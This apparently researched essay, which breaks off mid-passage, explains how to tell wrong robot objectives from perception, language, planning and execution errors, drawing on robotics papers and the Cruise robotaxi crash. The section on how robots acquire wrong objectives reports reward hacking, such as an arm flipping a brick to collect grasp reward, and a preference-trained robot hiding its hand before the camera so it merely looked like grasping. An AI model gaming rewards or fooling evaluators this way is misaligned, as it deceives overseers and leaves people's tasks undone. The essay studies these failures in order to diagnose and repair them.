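# Telling wrong objectives from execution errors in diagnosing robot failures

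## Robot objectives, robot actions and what counts as a failure

Diagnosing a robot failure means finding out why the robot did not do what a person wanted, precisely enough to choose a repair. Two kinds of failure often look alike from outside but need different repairs. If the robot pursued the wrong objective, someone has to change its goal or the training that produced the goal. If it pursued the right objective but failed to achieve it, someone has to repair the gripper, the motors or the software that controls them.

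Suppose a person tells a one-armed kitchen robot to put a mug in the dish rack. A video shows the arm lifting the mug out of the sink and carrying it towards the rack. Over the counter, the mug leaves the gripper. It either lands on the counter or rolls off the edge onto the floor.

The robot in that video may have dropped the mug because its grip was weak. In that case, its software had located the mug and the rack and planned a path that ended over the rack, but the fingers closed too loosely on a wet handle and the mug slid out. Another possibility is that the grip was fine and the robot let go because of how it was trained. Whoever set up the training gave it points for every item it cleared from the sink, regardless of where the item went. The quickest way to earn those points is to let go as soon as the mug is over the counter, so the robot learned to do that, and its gripper opened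 on command. Rubber fingertips would fix the weak grip, but in the second case they would only hold the mug more securely until the gripper opened.

Handling mugs remains hard for robots. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Google DeepMind's model Gemini Robotics 2.5, cites company figures showing that the model succeeds in 75% of attempts to take down a hanging cup and put it on a table, up from 29% with the earlier model. A success rate doesn't show why the remaining quarter of attempts fail.

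*Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction* (Honig and Oron-Gilad, 2018) adopts a definition of failure as a degraded state that makes a system's behaviour deviate from "ideal, normal, or correct functionality". A failure results from an error, which is a system state that can lead to failure, and an error results from a fault, which is whatever put the system in that state. In the paper's example, poor lighting is the fault and bad face recognition is the error. The weak grip fits this scheme, but the sink-clearing robot fits it badly because nothing in the robot has degraded and it works exactly as its training shaped it. Its behaviour counts as a failure only when compared with the *intended objective*, which is what the person responsible for the robot actually wants it to achieve.

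Honig and Oron-Gilad also count perceived failures, since people sometimes mistake deliberate but unexpected behaviour for a malfunction. A robot that sets the mug down to move a plate out of the rack has not failed yet, even if it seems to have failed at that moment in the video. Honig and Oron-Gilad cite research in which even trained roboticists often could not tell the cause of a failure from its symptoms.

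### From instruction to movement

The robot turns the instruction into movement in several stages. Cameras supply images, and joint sensors measure the arm's position. The software then has to link the words of the instruction to things in the scene, matching "mug" to one object among the dishes and "dish rack" to one region of the counter. Roboticists call this language grounding. Planning turns the goal into steps: reach, grasp, lift, carry, lower and release. Control adjusts the motors many times a second to keep the arm on the planned path.

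Some current systems divide this work between two neural networks. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes a reasoning model that processes the user's instruction, works out the steps and tracks progress. A separate *vision-language-action model* (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot actions. In her example, a humanoid robot is told to put a watering can into a green bin on a bottom shelf. It walks to a table, picks up the can, walks to the shelves and puts the can in the bin.

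The reasoning model also has to detect when a step is finished, and it is often wrong. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, tested it on video frames sorted into five bands of progress, from the first fifth of a task to the last. It picked the right band 57.4% of the time. A mug could therefore end up on the counter because the planning software marked the carrying step complete too early and called for the release.

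When one vision-language-action model (VLA) does all these jobs, the boundaries between them are unclear. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) describes the approach as combining perception, language understanding and action prediction "within a single trainable model". The network still has to find the mug and head for the rack, but it may have no written plan for an engineer to read.

### Where the objective sits

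A robot's *objective* is what its behaviour is directed at achieving. In a hand-programmed robot, the objective is written in the code. A programmer specifies the coordinates of the rack, the height at which to open the gripper and a test for when the job is done. If the programmer enters the counter's coordinates instead of the rack's, anyone who can read the program can find the error.

Other robots work from a *reward function*, a rule that scores behaviour numerically. Some use it to choose actions as they run. *World-Value-Action Model* (2026) describes model predictive control, in which the controller predicts where each candidate sequence of actions would lead over a short horizon and selects the sequence with the highest expected total of γⁱR(sₜ₊ᵢ, aₜ₊ᵢ). Here R is the reward for taking action a in state s, i counts the steps ahead, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later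 rewards count for less. A change to R therefore alters the robot's next decision.

More often, the reward is used earlier, in training. Reinforcement learning adjusts a *policy*, the rule or network that turns observations into actions, until the policy collects a high score. Afterwards the robot can run on the policy alone. The robot's objective could then mean either the reward as written or whatever the trained policy's behaviour is actually directed at, and the two can differ. The written reward can also be wrong in itself. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) repeats an old example in which a cleaning robot that earns reward for the dust it collects does best by dumping the dust out and sweeping it up again.

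A VLA usually has no written objective. *Vision-Language-Action in Robotics* (2026), a survey of the field's data, writes such a model as a = π(o, l), where the policy π maps an observation o and an instruction l to an action a. According to *LA4VLA* (2026), VLAs are usually trained on many robot demonstrations, each with camera images, actions and an instruction that specifies the goal. Training adjusts the network until the demonstrators' actions become probable, given the images and the instruction. It does not score outcomes, such as whether a mug ends up in the rack or on the counter.

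The instruction names a goal, but whether the robot's behaviour is directed at that goal depends on what the demonstrations had in common. If the rack stood at the left end of the counter in every recording, the network may have learned to carry mugs to the left. Bobu and colleagues warn of such spurious correlations in networks that map observations directly to behaviour. Saying that a VLA has an objective is therefore a claim about its behaviour in many situations, for instance that it will take the mug to the rack wherever the rack stands. Some VLAs do receive a reward during training. For example, the company Physical Intelligence uses reinforcement learning to train π*0.6, a VLA it announced in November 2025.

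### Teaching an objective

People can also teach a robot an objective without writing it down. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes three ways to do this, using the example of a factory arm that has to attach a chair leg. All three also apply to the kitchen. In a *demonstration*, the person holds the arm and guides it through the whole task, from sink to rack. In a *correction*, the robot moves by itself and the person pushes, pulls or twists the arm to fix part of the motion, perhaps to lift the mug clear of a glass. In a *preference comparison*, the person watches several attempts and ranks them without touching the robot.

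Learning methods use this input differently. Bobu and colleagues describe imitation learning as copying the person's policy, including its flaws. Reward learning treats the input as evidence about a reward function in the person's head and tries to recover that function. This tends to work better in new situations, but it requires a model of how people choose and a great deal of data.

A common form of reward learning, which Mehta and Losey explain before they depart from it, scores each state as r(s) = θ · φ(s). The features φ(s) are measurements such as the mug's distance from the rack or its tilt, and the weights θ express how much each one matters to the person. The programmer supplies the features and the robot estimates the weights by Bayes' rule:

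P(θ | D, C, Q) ∝ P(D | θ) · P(C | θ) · P(Q | θ) · P(θ)

D, C and Q stand for the demonstrations, corrections and preference rankings. The first three terms on the right measure how well a given set of weights explains what the person did. They are based on the assumption that people are roughly competent, meaning that a demonstration becomes exponentially more probable as its total reward rises. The list of features is the weak point, because if no feature records whether the mug is in the rack, no choice of weights can express what the person wants. Mehta and Losey's own method doesn't use a fixed list of features. Instead, it trains a neural network to score the person's motions higher than slightly altered versions of them.

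Corrections are hard to interpret because one push changes many things. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that when a person drags a robot arm away from a laptop, the arm also moves away from the table edge, takes a longer path and changes posture. They tested a scene in which a cup stood next to the laptop but only the laptop mattered, using example motions they generated themselves. None of their four learning models singled out the laptop when learning from motions of the arm. When they kept the arm's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead, one model came close to the true preference.

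A correction does not necessarily show the person's ideal motion. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, use 876 corrections from 120 people and assume only that the corrected motion is better than the one it replaced. They also note that people's decisions to step in do not always match whether the robot actually succeeded or failed. A physical correction shows that the person disliked something, but that is not enough to diagnose a failure.

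### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The distinction between a wrong aim and a failed action comes from the psychology of human error. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as the performance of an action the person did not intend. In one of his examples, a driver means to go to the fish store, which is on almost the same route as home, but misses the turn and drives home instead. Norman's later *Design rules based on analyses of human error* describes a slip as a case in which the intention was proper but the results did not conform to it.

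In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, the psychologist James Reason classifies errors by first asking whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip if the person carried out the right plan badly, or a lapse if the person lost track of the plan. If the actions went as planned but did not achieve the desired outcome, the error is probably a mistake, which is a fault in the plan itself. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip, a nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse, and a physician who adjusts a dose with the wrong formula has made a mistake.

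The terms "slip", "lapse" and "mistake" transfer to robots fairly well. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) use them for robot arms in a video study, *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*. It is a slip when a mug slides out of wet fingers, a lapse when the arm freezes halfway to the rack, and a mistake when the arm delivers the mug to the wrong place.

The fit is imperfect in two places, though. Reason's questions concern one person whose plan falls short of their own goal. With a robot there are two parties, and the sink-clearing robot achieves its own objective perfectly but not its owner's. Norman mentions errors in determining goals, but he groups them with faulty decision making and problem solving as things that are not slips, and sets the whole group aside.

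The boundary between slips and mistakes is also unclear for errors of perception. Reason lists misidentifying objects among slips and lapses, and Norman treats a misread situation as a source of slips. Violette and colleagues count handling the wrong object as a mistake. Their boundary is more useful for repairing robots, because an arm that wrongly carries the sugar bowl to the rack with a firm grip and a smooth motion does not need a better gripper.

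### A working definition

Reason's questions can be applied to robots if we replace the actor's own goal with what the person wanted. For any failed attempt, we can ask whether the person would have got what they wanted if every action had produced the effect that the robot's plan or policy called for. If so, the cause is an execution error; otherwise, the fault lies in a stage before execution.

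If the fingers had held in the weak-grip case, the mug would have reached the rack, so the answer is yes. For the sink-clearing robot, we don't need to imagine anything because every action went as intended. The answer is no, since the gripper opened when it was supposed to and the mug is on the counter.

Whether an action failed depends on how it is described. Suppose a gripper drops a wet ceramic mug because its controller commanded a squeeze of five newtons, which was too little. The gripper delivered exactly five newtons, so the action succeeded as a motor command, and the dropped mug would count as an upstream fault. But the purpose of the action was to hold the mug, and it failed at that. The definition has to describe actions by their purpose, because motors mostly do what their controllers command, and almost any execution error could otherwise pass for a planning fault. If a VLA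 outputs only joint movements, someone has to infer the purpose, which can be difficult.

A frozen arm may or may not be an execution error. If the policy commanded a movement and a joint jammed, it is one, because perfect execution would have delivered the mug. If the policy stopped commanding movement, there was no action to execute wrongly, so the fault lies upstream of execution.

Norman remarks that most slips have several causes, and a robot may well have both the sink-clearing reward and the weak grip. The definition then correctly gives the answer no, since a perfect grip would not have put the mug in the rack, but the gripper still needs repair. A no shows that something upstream of the execution is wrong, but not whether the execution was sound.

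If perfect movement would not have prevented a failure, the objective is not necessarily at fault. Suppose a robot told to put a mug in the dish rack grips it firmly but leaves it on the counter. The vision software may have mistaken a white tray for the rack. The robot may have located everything correctly but linked the words "dish rack" to the drying mat. The planner may have ended the path too soon, or the reward function may have rewarded an empty sink. Perfect movement would have left the mug on the counter in all four cases, so asking whether it would have prevented the failure distinguishes movement errors from errors in perception, language, planning and the objective, but does not distinguish those four from one another. A new reward function would fix only the case in which the robot was rewarded for emptying the sink.

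## Five kinds of cause: perception, language, planning, movement and objective

The table defines five kinds of cause by the repair each one needs. The trace is the evidence an error leaves in the robot's logs, sensor readings or behaviour.

| Kind of error | Definition | Mug example | Trace | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | The robot's record of the scene is wrong. | The vision software places the rack ten centimetres to the left of its true position. | Estimated positions or labels disagree with the real scene. | Better cameras, lighting, calibration or training images |
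| Language | The record of the scene is right, but the software links the words to the wrong object, place or action. | The software finds both the rack and the drying mat, and links "dish rack" to the mat. | The object list is correct but the selection is wrong, and rewording the instruction may change it. | A clearer instruction, a question to the user, or training on more wordings |
| Planning | The scene and the goal are right, but the steps would not achieve the goal, or the robot cannot perform them. | The plan lowers the mug into a slot that a plate already fills. | A step is missing, out of order or impossible. | A better planner, or a check on each plan before it runs |
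| Movement (execution error) | The steps are right, but the arm or gripper does not bring about their effect. | The mug slides out of wet fingers. | The measured position departs from the commanded one, or the object slips in the closed gripper. | Gripper, motors or controller |
| Objective | The behaviour is directed at something other than what the person wants. | The reward counts items that leave the sink. | The logs contain no error, and the same wrong outcome recurs across scenes and wordings. | A new reward function or new training data, then retraining |

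Some of these traces appear in a program's error messages. *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) sorts failed robot programs by applying fixed rules to these messages. A report that the image model SAM3 "could not localize 'ring'" counts as a perception failure. A report that the planner found no workable grasp or path counts as a planning refusal. Such refusals make up 45% of the failures in a task where the robot hangs up a tool. The sink-clearing robot would produce no such message, because none of its software runs into a problem.

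Choosing a target the robot cannot reach is a planning error. *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?* (2026) tests a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text and produces text, as the controller of a simulated arm. In some failed trials, the model's target position was beyond the arm's reach. The arm stopped 6 to 7 centimetres short, and the software never reported the position as unreachable. The gap between commanded and actual position looks like a movement error, and perfect execution might well have completed the task, but repairing the motors would not extend the arm's reach. The test of imagining perfect execution therefore has to include only movements the robot's body can make.

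### Three pairs that are easy to confuse

A robot that leaves the mug in the sink may not have seen it, or may have seen it without linking it to the word "mug". The message about the ring fits both possibilities, since SAM3 searches an image for whatever a phrase describes. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) puts both into one class of detection failures, which covers objects that are hidden, absent or badly lit, as well as instructions that use a name missing from the robot's label set. This grouping makes sense for a study of when a robot should ask a person for help, because in both cases the robot cannot find what it was told to fetch. It is less useful for choosing a repair, because a brighter lamp would help with bad lighting but not with a missing name.

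*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) separates detection failures, in which the object detector missed something or reported something that was not there, from grounding failures, in which the system linked the instruction to the wrong object. The researchers ran 70 trials per method on a Fetch robot, a wheeled base with one arm, using deliberately vague instructions such as "pick all medical objects". The language model GPT-5.1, choosing actions by itself, had 26 grounding failures and one detection failure. When it was given the researchers' own software for detecting, matching and grasping objects, it had 28 grounding failures and one detection failure. Three other versions, which estimated how likely each object was to match the words and could ask a person when unsure, had between two and nine grounding failures.

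So better perception software did not fix the language errors, but estimating uncertainty and asking questions removed most of them. However, vague instructions make grounding failures more likely, so these counts are weak evidence of how common such failures are when people speak plainly.

A single misreading can also look exactly like a wrong objective. In *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, Zhang, Qi and Zheng (2025) tested four learned policies on a two-armed robot. In one trial, they told the robot to put a sponge in a pot, but it began to clean a dish with the sponge instead. They classify this as a problem with instruction adherence and attribute it to habits learned from the training data.

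That trial fits two diagnoses. If the robot puts the sponge in the pot when someone rephrases the request, it misread the original wording. If it cleans the dish whenever a dish and a sponge are in view, whatever the instruction, its behaviour is directed at cleaning dishes. Zhang, Qi and Zheng recommend training on more varied wordings and on contrasting examples that rule out the wrong match. Varied wordings would mainly fix the misreading, while a mislearned objective needs contrasting examples, such as demonstrations in which the same dish and sponge appear with different instructions and lead to different actions.

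Language can affect failures that look like missed grasps. In a simulation, Zhang, Qi and Zheng told the policy π0 to pick up a blue cube, and it did so about 75% of the time. When told to put the blue cube on top of a red one, it picked up the blue cube only about 35% of the time. Both tasks used the same gripper and should start with the same movement. An engineer who saw only the missed grasps would probably look for the fault in the arm.

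The third pair is a bad plan and a bad objective, both of which produce steps that end in the wrong place. Suppose a planner scores candidate plans with a reward function and picks one that leaves the mug on the counter instead of in the rack. If the function gives a higher score to a plan that ends in the rack, the search missed the better plan and the planner needs work. If the function gives the counter plan the higher score, the objective is wrong and improving the search won't fix the failure.

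Planners that write their steps as text usually have no such score. If one writes "grasp the mug, lift it out of the sink, release it", it may have dropped the final steps by accident, or it may have learned in training that an empty sink completes the job. Plans for other dishes and destinations would help distinguish these causes, since an accidental omission should appear in only some plans, while a planner with the wrong objective should leave out the destination nearly every time. A consistent planning bug could also produce that pattern, so repetition alone does not prove that the objective is wrong.

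### What published taxonomies are for

Most published taxonomies divide failures differently because they aren't meant for choosing a repair. Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed 52 studies to help untrained users deal with robot failures. They mainly divide failures into technical failures, which come from hardware or software, and interaction failures, which come from uncertainties in dealing with the environment, other agents and people. Interaction failures include breaches of social norms and errors by the human user. They also rate each failure by its functional severity and by its social severity, meaning how far it threatens people's future acceptance of the robot. A dropped mug, for example, might have low functional severity but high social severity.

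This scheme has no separate categories for perception, language and planning. A wrong objective could count as a software failure, because software failures include design failures. Honig and Oron-Gilad take the idea of design failures from an earlier taxonomy by Carlson and Murphy, where the example is a robot programmed to greet people with "goodbye". A badly written reward fits the category well, but an objective that a network learned from demonstrations fits less well because nobody designed it.

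Tolmeijer, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *Taxonomy of Trust-Relevant Failures and Mitigation Strategies*, sort failures into four types by how they damage trust. In a design failure, the robot acts as it was meant to but, in retrospect, should not have. In a system failure, such as a crash, the robot acts in a way that was not intended and that it should not have. In an expectation failure, the robot behaves properly and as intended but surprises the user. The fourth type is user error.

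The sink-clearing robot is hard to classify. Its designer meant to reward an empty sink but never meant the robot to drop mugs on the counter, so this is a system failure on a strict reading, the same type as a broken scanner, and a design failure on a looser one. The choice matters because Tolmeijer and colleagues list a fix among the responses to system failures, but for design failures they list only interaction design, explanation and apology, none of which changes a reward function.

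Researchers who train AI models to detect failures need something else, namely large numbers of labelled examples. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, produced them by altering records of successful robot attempts. They define a planning failure as a wrong breakdown of the task into subtasks, and an execution failure as an unsuccessful attempt at a subtask. Their five planning failures are:

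- a wrong object
- a wrong placement or object state
- a wrong order
- a missing subtask
- subtasks that contradict each other

Their four execution failures in simulation are a gripper that does not close, a wrong placement or state, a wrong object, and an imprecise grasp or push.

Wrong objects and wrong placements appear in both lists because failures are classified by comparing them with the written plan. If the plan names the sugar bowl when it should name the mug, the failure counts as planning. If the plan correctly names the mug but the arm takes the sugar bowl, the failure counts as execution, even if the error came from the vision software. This distinction can't be made for a VLA without a written plan.

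Pacaud and colleagues sometimes kept a real-robot recording and changed the text paired with it. For example, a video of an arm putting a mug in a rack is labelled an execution failure when paired with the instruction to put the mug on a tray. The label correctly marks a mismatch, but no robot error caused it, since the robot did what its operator wanted. A robot that really received the tray instruction could produce the same video through a language error or a mislearned objective. A model can learn to notice the mismatch from such examples, but not what caused it.

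AHA, an earlier taxonomy for detectors by Duan and colleagues, focuses even more on movement. *I-FailSense* (2025) points out that six of AHA's seven categories are control errors, such as an incomplete grasp, and only "wrong target object" concerns a mismatch with the instruction.

Domae, Shirai and colleagues (2026), in *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, examine what goes wrong when engineers move a trained model to a robot with a different body. They sort the causes into four groups: semantics and perception, robot data and interfaces, correspondence between bodies, and execution on the new robot. They list "wrong goal" under semantics and perception, but use it to mean that the system misunderstood the instruction or misidentified the object. A model that understood both and still pursued something else does not clearly fit any of the four groups. Neighbouring stages are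 also hard to separate in practice. Three of the researchers independently judged at which stage the main robot-specific work remained for 21 groups of methods, and all three agreed on only ten.

The table compares six of these schemes, using the example of a robot that takes the sugar bowl to the rack instead of the mug.

| Taxonomy | Purpose | Sugar bowl in the rack | Place for a wrong objective |
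|---|---|---|---|
| Honig and Oron-Gilad | Helping untrained users handle failures | Usually a software failure | Design failures, within software |
| Tolmeijer and colleagues | Preventing and repairing loss of trust | System failure | Design failures, if the designer meant the behaviour |
| Pacaud and colleagues | Training a failure detector | Planning or execution, depending on the written plan | None |
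| Domae and colleagues | Reporting the work of moving a model to a new robot | Semantics and perception, if the robot misidentified the mug | None |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues | Comparing ways of handling uncertainty | Grounding failure, or grasping failure if the system had selected the mug | None |
| Zhang, Qi and Zheng | Comparing learned policies | Instruction adherence | None |

The share of failures assigned to each cause therefore can't be compared between these schemes, even where the category names match. A grasping failure on the Fetch robot can mean that the hand closed on a neighbouring object, while in other schemes picking the wrong object counts as a language failure.

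### Labelling a trial by its earliest causal error

One error often leads to another, so an annotator who has to choose one label needs a rule. Zhang, Qi and Zheng replayed the logs and multi-camera videos of every failed trial and labelled each trial by its earliest causal error, the first error that led to the eventual failure. If the gripper closes slightly off-centre on the sponge and the arm later drifts off course, the trial counts as a grasp error. This rule is sensible because correcting the drift would leave the bad grasp in place.

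Classifying a failure by its earliest error gives a good answer in a case from *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026), where an AI agent had to fit a cube through the right hole in a shape sorter. The agent mistook the rectangular opening for the square one and pushed the cube against it with increasing force until the arm triggered a protective stop. The earliest error was in perception, although the last event in the log suggests a problem with force control. Pushing more gently would not have got the cube through the wrong hole.

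Still, pushing harder and harder was also a fault. An agent that gave up on the hole after two attempts might have looked again and found the square one. In the same experiments, the agent recovered from a faulty assumption in 10 of its 30 successful trials, so an early error does not have to end in failure. Giving each failure a single label leaves out the failure to recover. *Asynchronous Reasoning and Control for Efficient Robot Manipulation* (2026) records the type of failure separately from the way the episode ended. In 79% of its 231 failed episodes, the agent stopped before its simulation time ran out because it reached its limit on planning turns, gave up or wrongly declared success. Keeping both records shows where the first error occurred and where the robot could still have recovered.

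Not everyone treats the earliest cause as primary. Domae and colleagues discuss a case in which a model correctly predicts how an object should move, but the gripper then slips. They call the slip the primary failure and say a possible secondary cause is that the model doesn't account for how the new hand makes contact. That omission came before the slip, so the earliest-causal-error rule could reverse the two labels and lead to repairing the model instead of the gripper.

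The percentages from Zhang, Qi and Zheng have a further problem. They divide 180 failures between task-level problems, which appear in the robot's behaviour, and model-level problems, which arise in perception, planning or the policy's inferences. Task-level problems make up about 75%:

- grasp errors, 32%
- release and placement errors, 18%
- drift during long movements, 15%
- instruction adherence, 10%

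Perception misalignment, a model-level problem, accounts for only 9%, but a failure can involve both levels. Zhang, Qi and Zheng attribute grasp errors mainly to drifting visual estimates and noisy depth sensing, so many of the failures in the 32% may have begun in perception. Their conclusion that most failures come from low-level inaccuracies in position and timing describes what the robots did better than why they did it. They acknowledge that many of the scenes are hard to trace to a single root cause.

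The rule fails altogether when the objective is wrong. In a recording of the sink-clearing robot, the first visible departure from the right behaviour is the gripper opening over the counter. Zhang, Qi and Zheng define a release error as a gripper that opens before the object has stable support, or that misses the target container, so the trial would count as a release error. For such errors they recommend checking for contact with the container and holding on briefly before letting go. That might keep the mug from falling, but the robot's objective would still leave out the rack. Someone made the causal error when writing the reward, long before the recording began, so the search for the earliest error has to include the training as well as the trial.

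### The Cruise collision

A road accident shows the same difficulty with much higher stakes. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. The car braked, hit her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later it started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

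Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Cruise's published summary, the car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. A mapping error contributed, because the software did not recognize that the car was already in the outermost lane. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), which works through the full reports, notes that Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Each part ran as built, but the car misread its situation, so in the terms used here the dragging began with a perception error.

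The repair matches that diagnosis. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driverless systems and describes an update to the collision detection software. The company says the car would have stayed where it was if it had had the update.

As the car pulled away, its left front wheel spun because the trapped pedestrian resisted the motion. The software detected the wheel slip and stopped the car, which may have prevented a drag of up to 100 feet, but it never recognized that a person was there. The wheel slip was the most obvious trace of the failure, but someone who had only the wheel data might have suspected a traction problem. A side camera had the pedestrian's legs in view throughout, and the software detected them briefly without classifying or tracking them.

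The earliest causal error depends on which event counts as the failure. In Koopman's timeline, the car's own predictions for the pedestrian and the other vehicle were consistent with a collision almost five seconds before impact, but the software did not account for that possibility. Two seconds before impact, it stopped tracking her reliably. She entered the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, and immediate braking would have avoided any contact, but the car sped up slightly. Exponent's summary points to the misclassified impact if the failure is the dragging, but the search has to start seconds earlier if the failure is hitting her at all. Even the misclassification traces back to the lost tracking, because the software used tracking data from just before the impact to judge what kind of collision had happened.

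Koopman also objects to the pullover. He argues that a car that has just hit what may be a person should not move again until a remote operator has looked. On this view, correct classification would have prevented this dragging, but the rule to pull over would have remained, and a similar misjudgement could still have caused a second injury. He suggests that criticism of earlier Cruise cars for blocking streets may have encouraged this design.

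If the designers gave too much weight to clearing the road, the objective was misspecified. If their priorities were right but they chose a rule that is safe only when the car has judged the impact correctly, the fault was in planning. The published findings are not enough to tell which, because Exponent's report is heavily redacted in places and safety engineering was outside its scope. The evidence supports a perception error and raises a serious question about the pullover rule, but it does not establish that the objective was wrong.

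### Failure counts without a category for the objective

Four of the six taxonomies in the table have no category for a wrong objective. The other two could hold at least some wrong objectives, but they come from research on how people respond to robots and provide no counts of diagnosed failures. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* explicitly excludes misspecified instructions, planning errors and hardware faults. The counts from the Fetch robot and from the benchmark of learned policies cannot show that wrong objectives are rare, because the annotators had no category for them.

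Any failures caused by wrong objectives went into other categories. If a robot lets go too early because of its reward, the failure looks like a release error. If it always carries mugs to the left, the failure looks like a placement error, and if it cleans every dish it sees, it looks like a failure to follow instructions. In the benchmark by Zhang, Qi and Zheng, release, placement and instruction problems account for 28% of the 180 failures, or about 50 trials. There is no reason to think most of these came from wrong objectives. Several of the cases they describe, such as a stacked block sliding off after a slightly crooked release, look like ordinary movement errors. But the labels don't show how many of the failures did come from wrong objectives.

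Failure counts also miss wrong objectives that produce the right result. Zhang, Qi and Zheng report that ACT, a policy trained separately for each task, cleaned the dish in 86% of trials with the objects in their usual places and in 36% when the researchers moved them. They found similar drops on other tasks and concluded from one of them that ACT had overfitted to the positions in its demonstrations. ACT may have learned to reach for a place on the table, a wrong objective that goes unnoticed as long as the sponge is there. Or it may have learned to reach for the sponge but be bad at finding it elsewhere, which is a perception error.

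In both cases the video shows a gripper closing on nothing, and the trial would probably count as a grasp error. For grasp errors, Zhang, Qi and Zheng recommend small corrections to the hand's position just before it closes. These corrections would help only if the arm was already heading for the sponge.

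## How a robot comes to have the wrong objective

A robot can end up with the wrong objective because someone wrote a bad reward function, because it learned the wrong thing from people, or because training tied its behaviour to something that merely accompanied the goal. Errors in an AI model that scores the robot's attempts can also cause this, as can a person's mistaken idea of what the robot can do. On video, these failures usually look like more ordinary problems, such as a clumsy grasp or a badly calibrated camera.

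### Rewards that someone wrote wrongly

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The arm learned nothing when rewarded only for finished stacks, because random movements almost never produce one. They added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, giving 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for a finished stack. Their program counted the brick as grasped when it was at least 3 centimetres above the table, assuming it could only get that high in the gripper.

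In one version, the program measured that height from the wrong point on the brick, so the arm learned to flip the brick over and collected the grasping reward without holding anything. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explains that the program used the brick's bottom face, which points upwards once the brick is upside down, and describes the reward as depending on the height of that face. A comment under the copy on the discussion forum LessWrong says more exactly that the arm earned a fixed bonus once the face was more than 3 centimetres up. After a flip, a proper grasp would therefore have earned no extra grasping reward.

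On video, the fingers reach the brick, push against it and leave it upside down on the table. An engineer who did not know the reward would probably suspect a bad approach angle or slippery fingers. Another mistake in the same reward led the arm to grip the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. A third led it to hold the brick and never stack it, because stacking it would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. That arm would look as if it had frozen halfway through the task.

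All this happened in simulation while Popov and colleagues were still designing the reward. Their final policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials, so the arm was capable of the task. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller reward would also have required the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the brick underneath. They add that a better learning algorithm is more likely to find such loopholes, so improving the training can make this kind of failure worse.

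### Objectives learned wrongly from people

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes training robots on people's preferences between pairs of short clips instead of on a written reward. One simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object.

This objective was mislearned rather than misspecified, because nobody wrote it down. The attempts looked like successes from the evaluators' camera, but from the side they would have looked like grasps that stopped short of the object, which are usually blamed on the robot's depth estimate. In this case, the people judging the clips had trouble with depth. OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made distances easier for them to judge. Comparisons can also mislead when an irrelevant feature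 happens to accompany the preferred behaviour. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) calls this problem reward confusion.

A robot can learn the wrong objective when demonstrations leave something out. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of a person who guides a robot arm as it carries a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and avoiding collisions, so the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. Later, the robot keeps the cup upright but passes uncomfortably close to the laptop. An observer might blame the camera calibration or a controller that cuts corners.

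The demonstrations fit two explanations. The person may not have minded how close the cup came to the laptop, or may have minded but been too busy with the cup to show it. Besides the usual weight θᵢ of each feature i, Merker and colleagues use a second number, βᵢ, for how consistently the demonstrations reflect that feature. The probability of a demonstrated motion τ is then

P(τ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ))

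where φᵢ(τ) is the feature's total value along the motion. Standard methods use one β for all features. Here, weight and consistency appear only as a product, so the laptop drops out of the sum if either is zero. If βᵢ is zero, every possible weight makes the demonstrations equally probable, and more demonstrations of the same kind won't help. A standard method would treat the varying distances as a sign that the laptop doesn't matter.

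To find neglected features, Merker and colleagues measure how much each one varies. A demonstrator who pays attention to the laptop keeps the arm at a similar distance every time, while an inattentive one does not. What counts as a lot of variation differs between features, so they simulated demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features and recorded the resulting variances. For each candidate set H of neglected features, the software then calculates

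P(H | σ²) ∝ P(H) · ∏ᵢ P(σᵢ² | oᵢ)

where σᵢ² is the observed variance of feature i, and oᵢ is 0 if H includes the feature and 1 if it doesn't. The software picks the most probable set. The prior P(H) comes from a language model, GPT-5.2, which judges whether a typical person would consider each feature necessary for the task.

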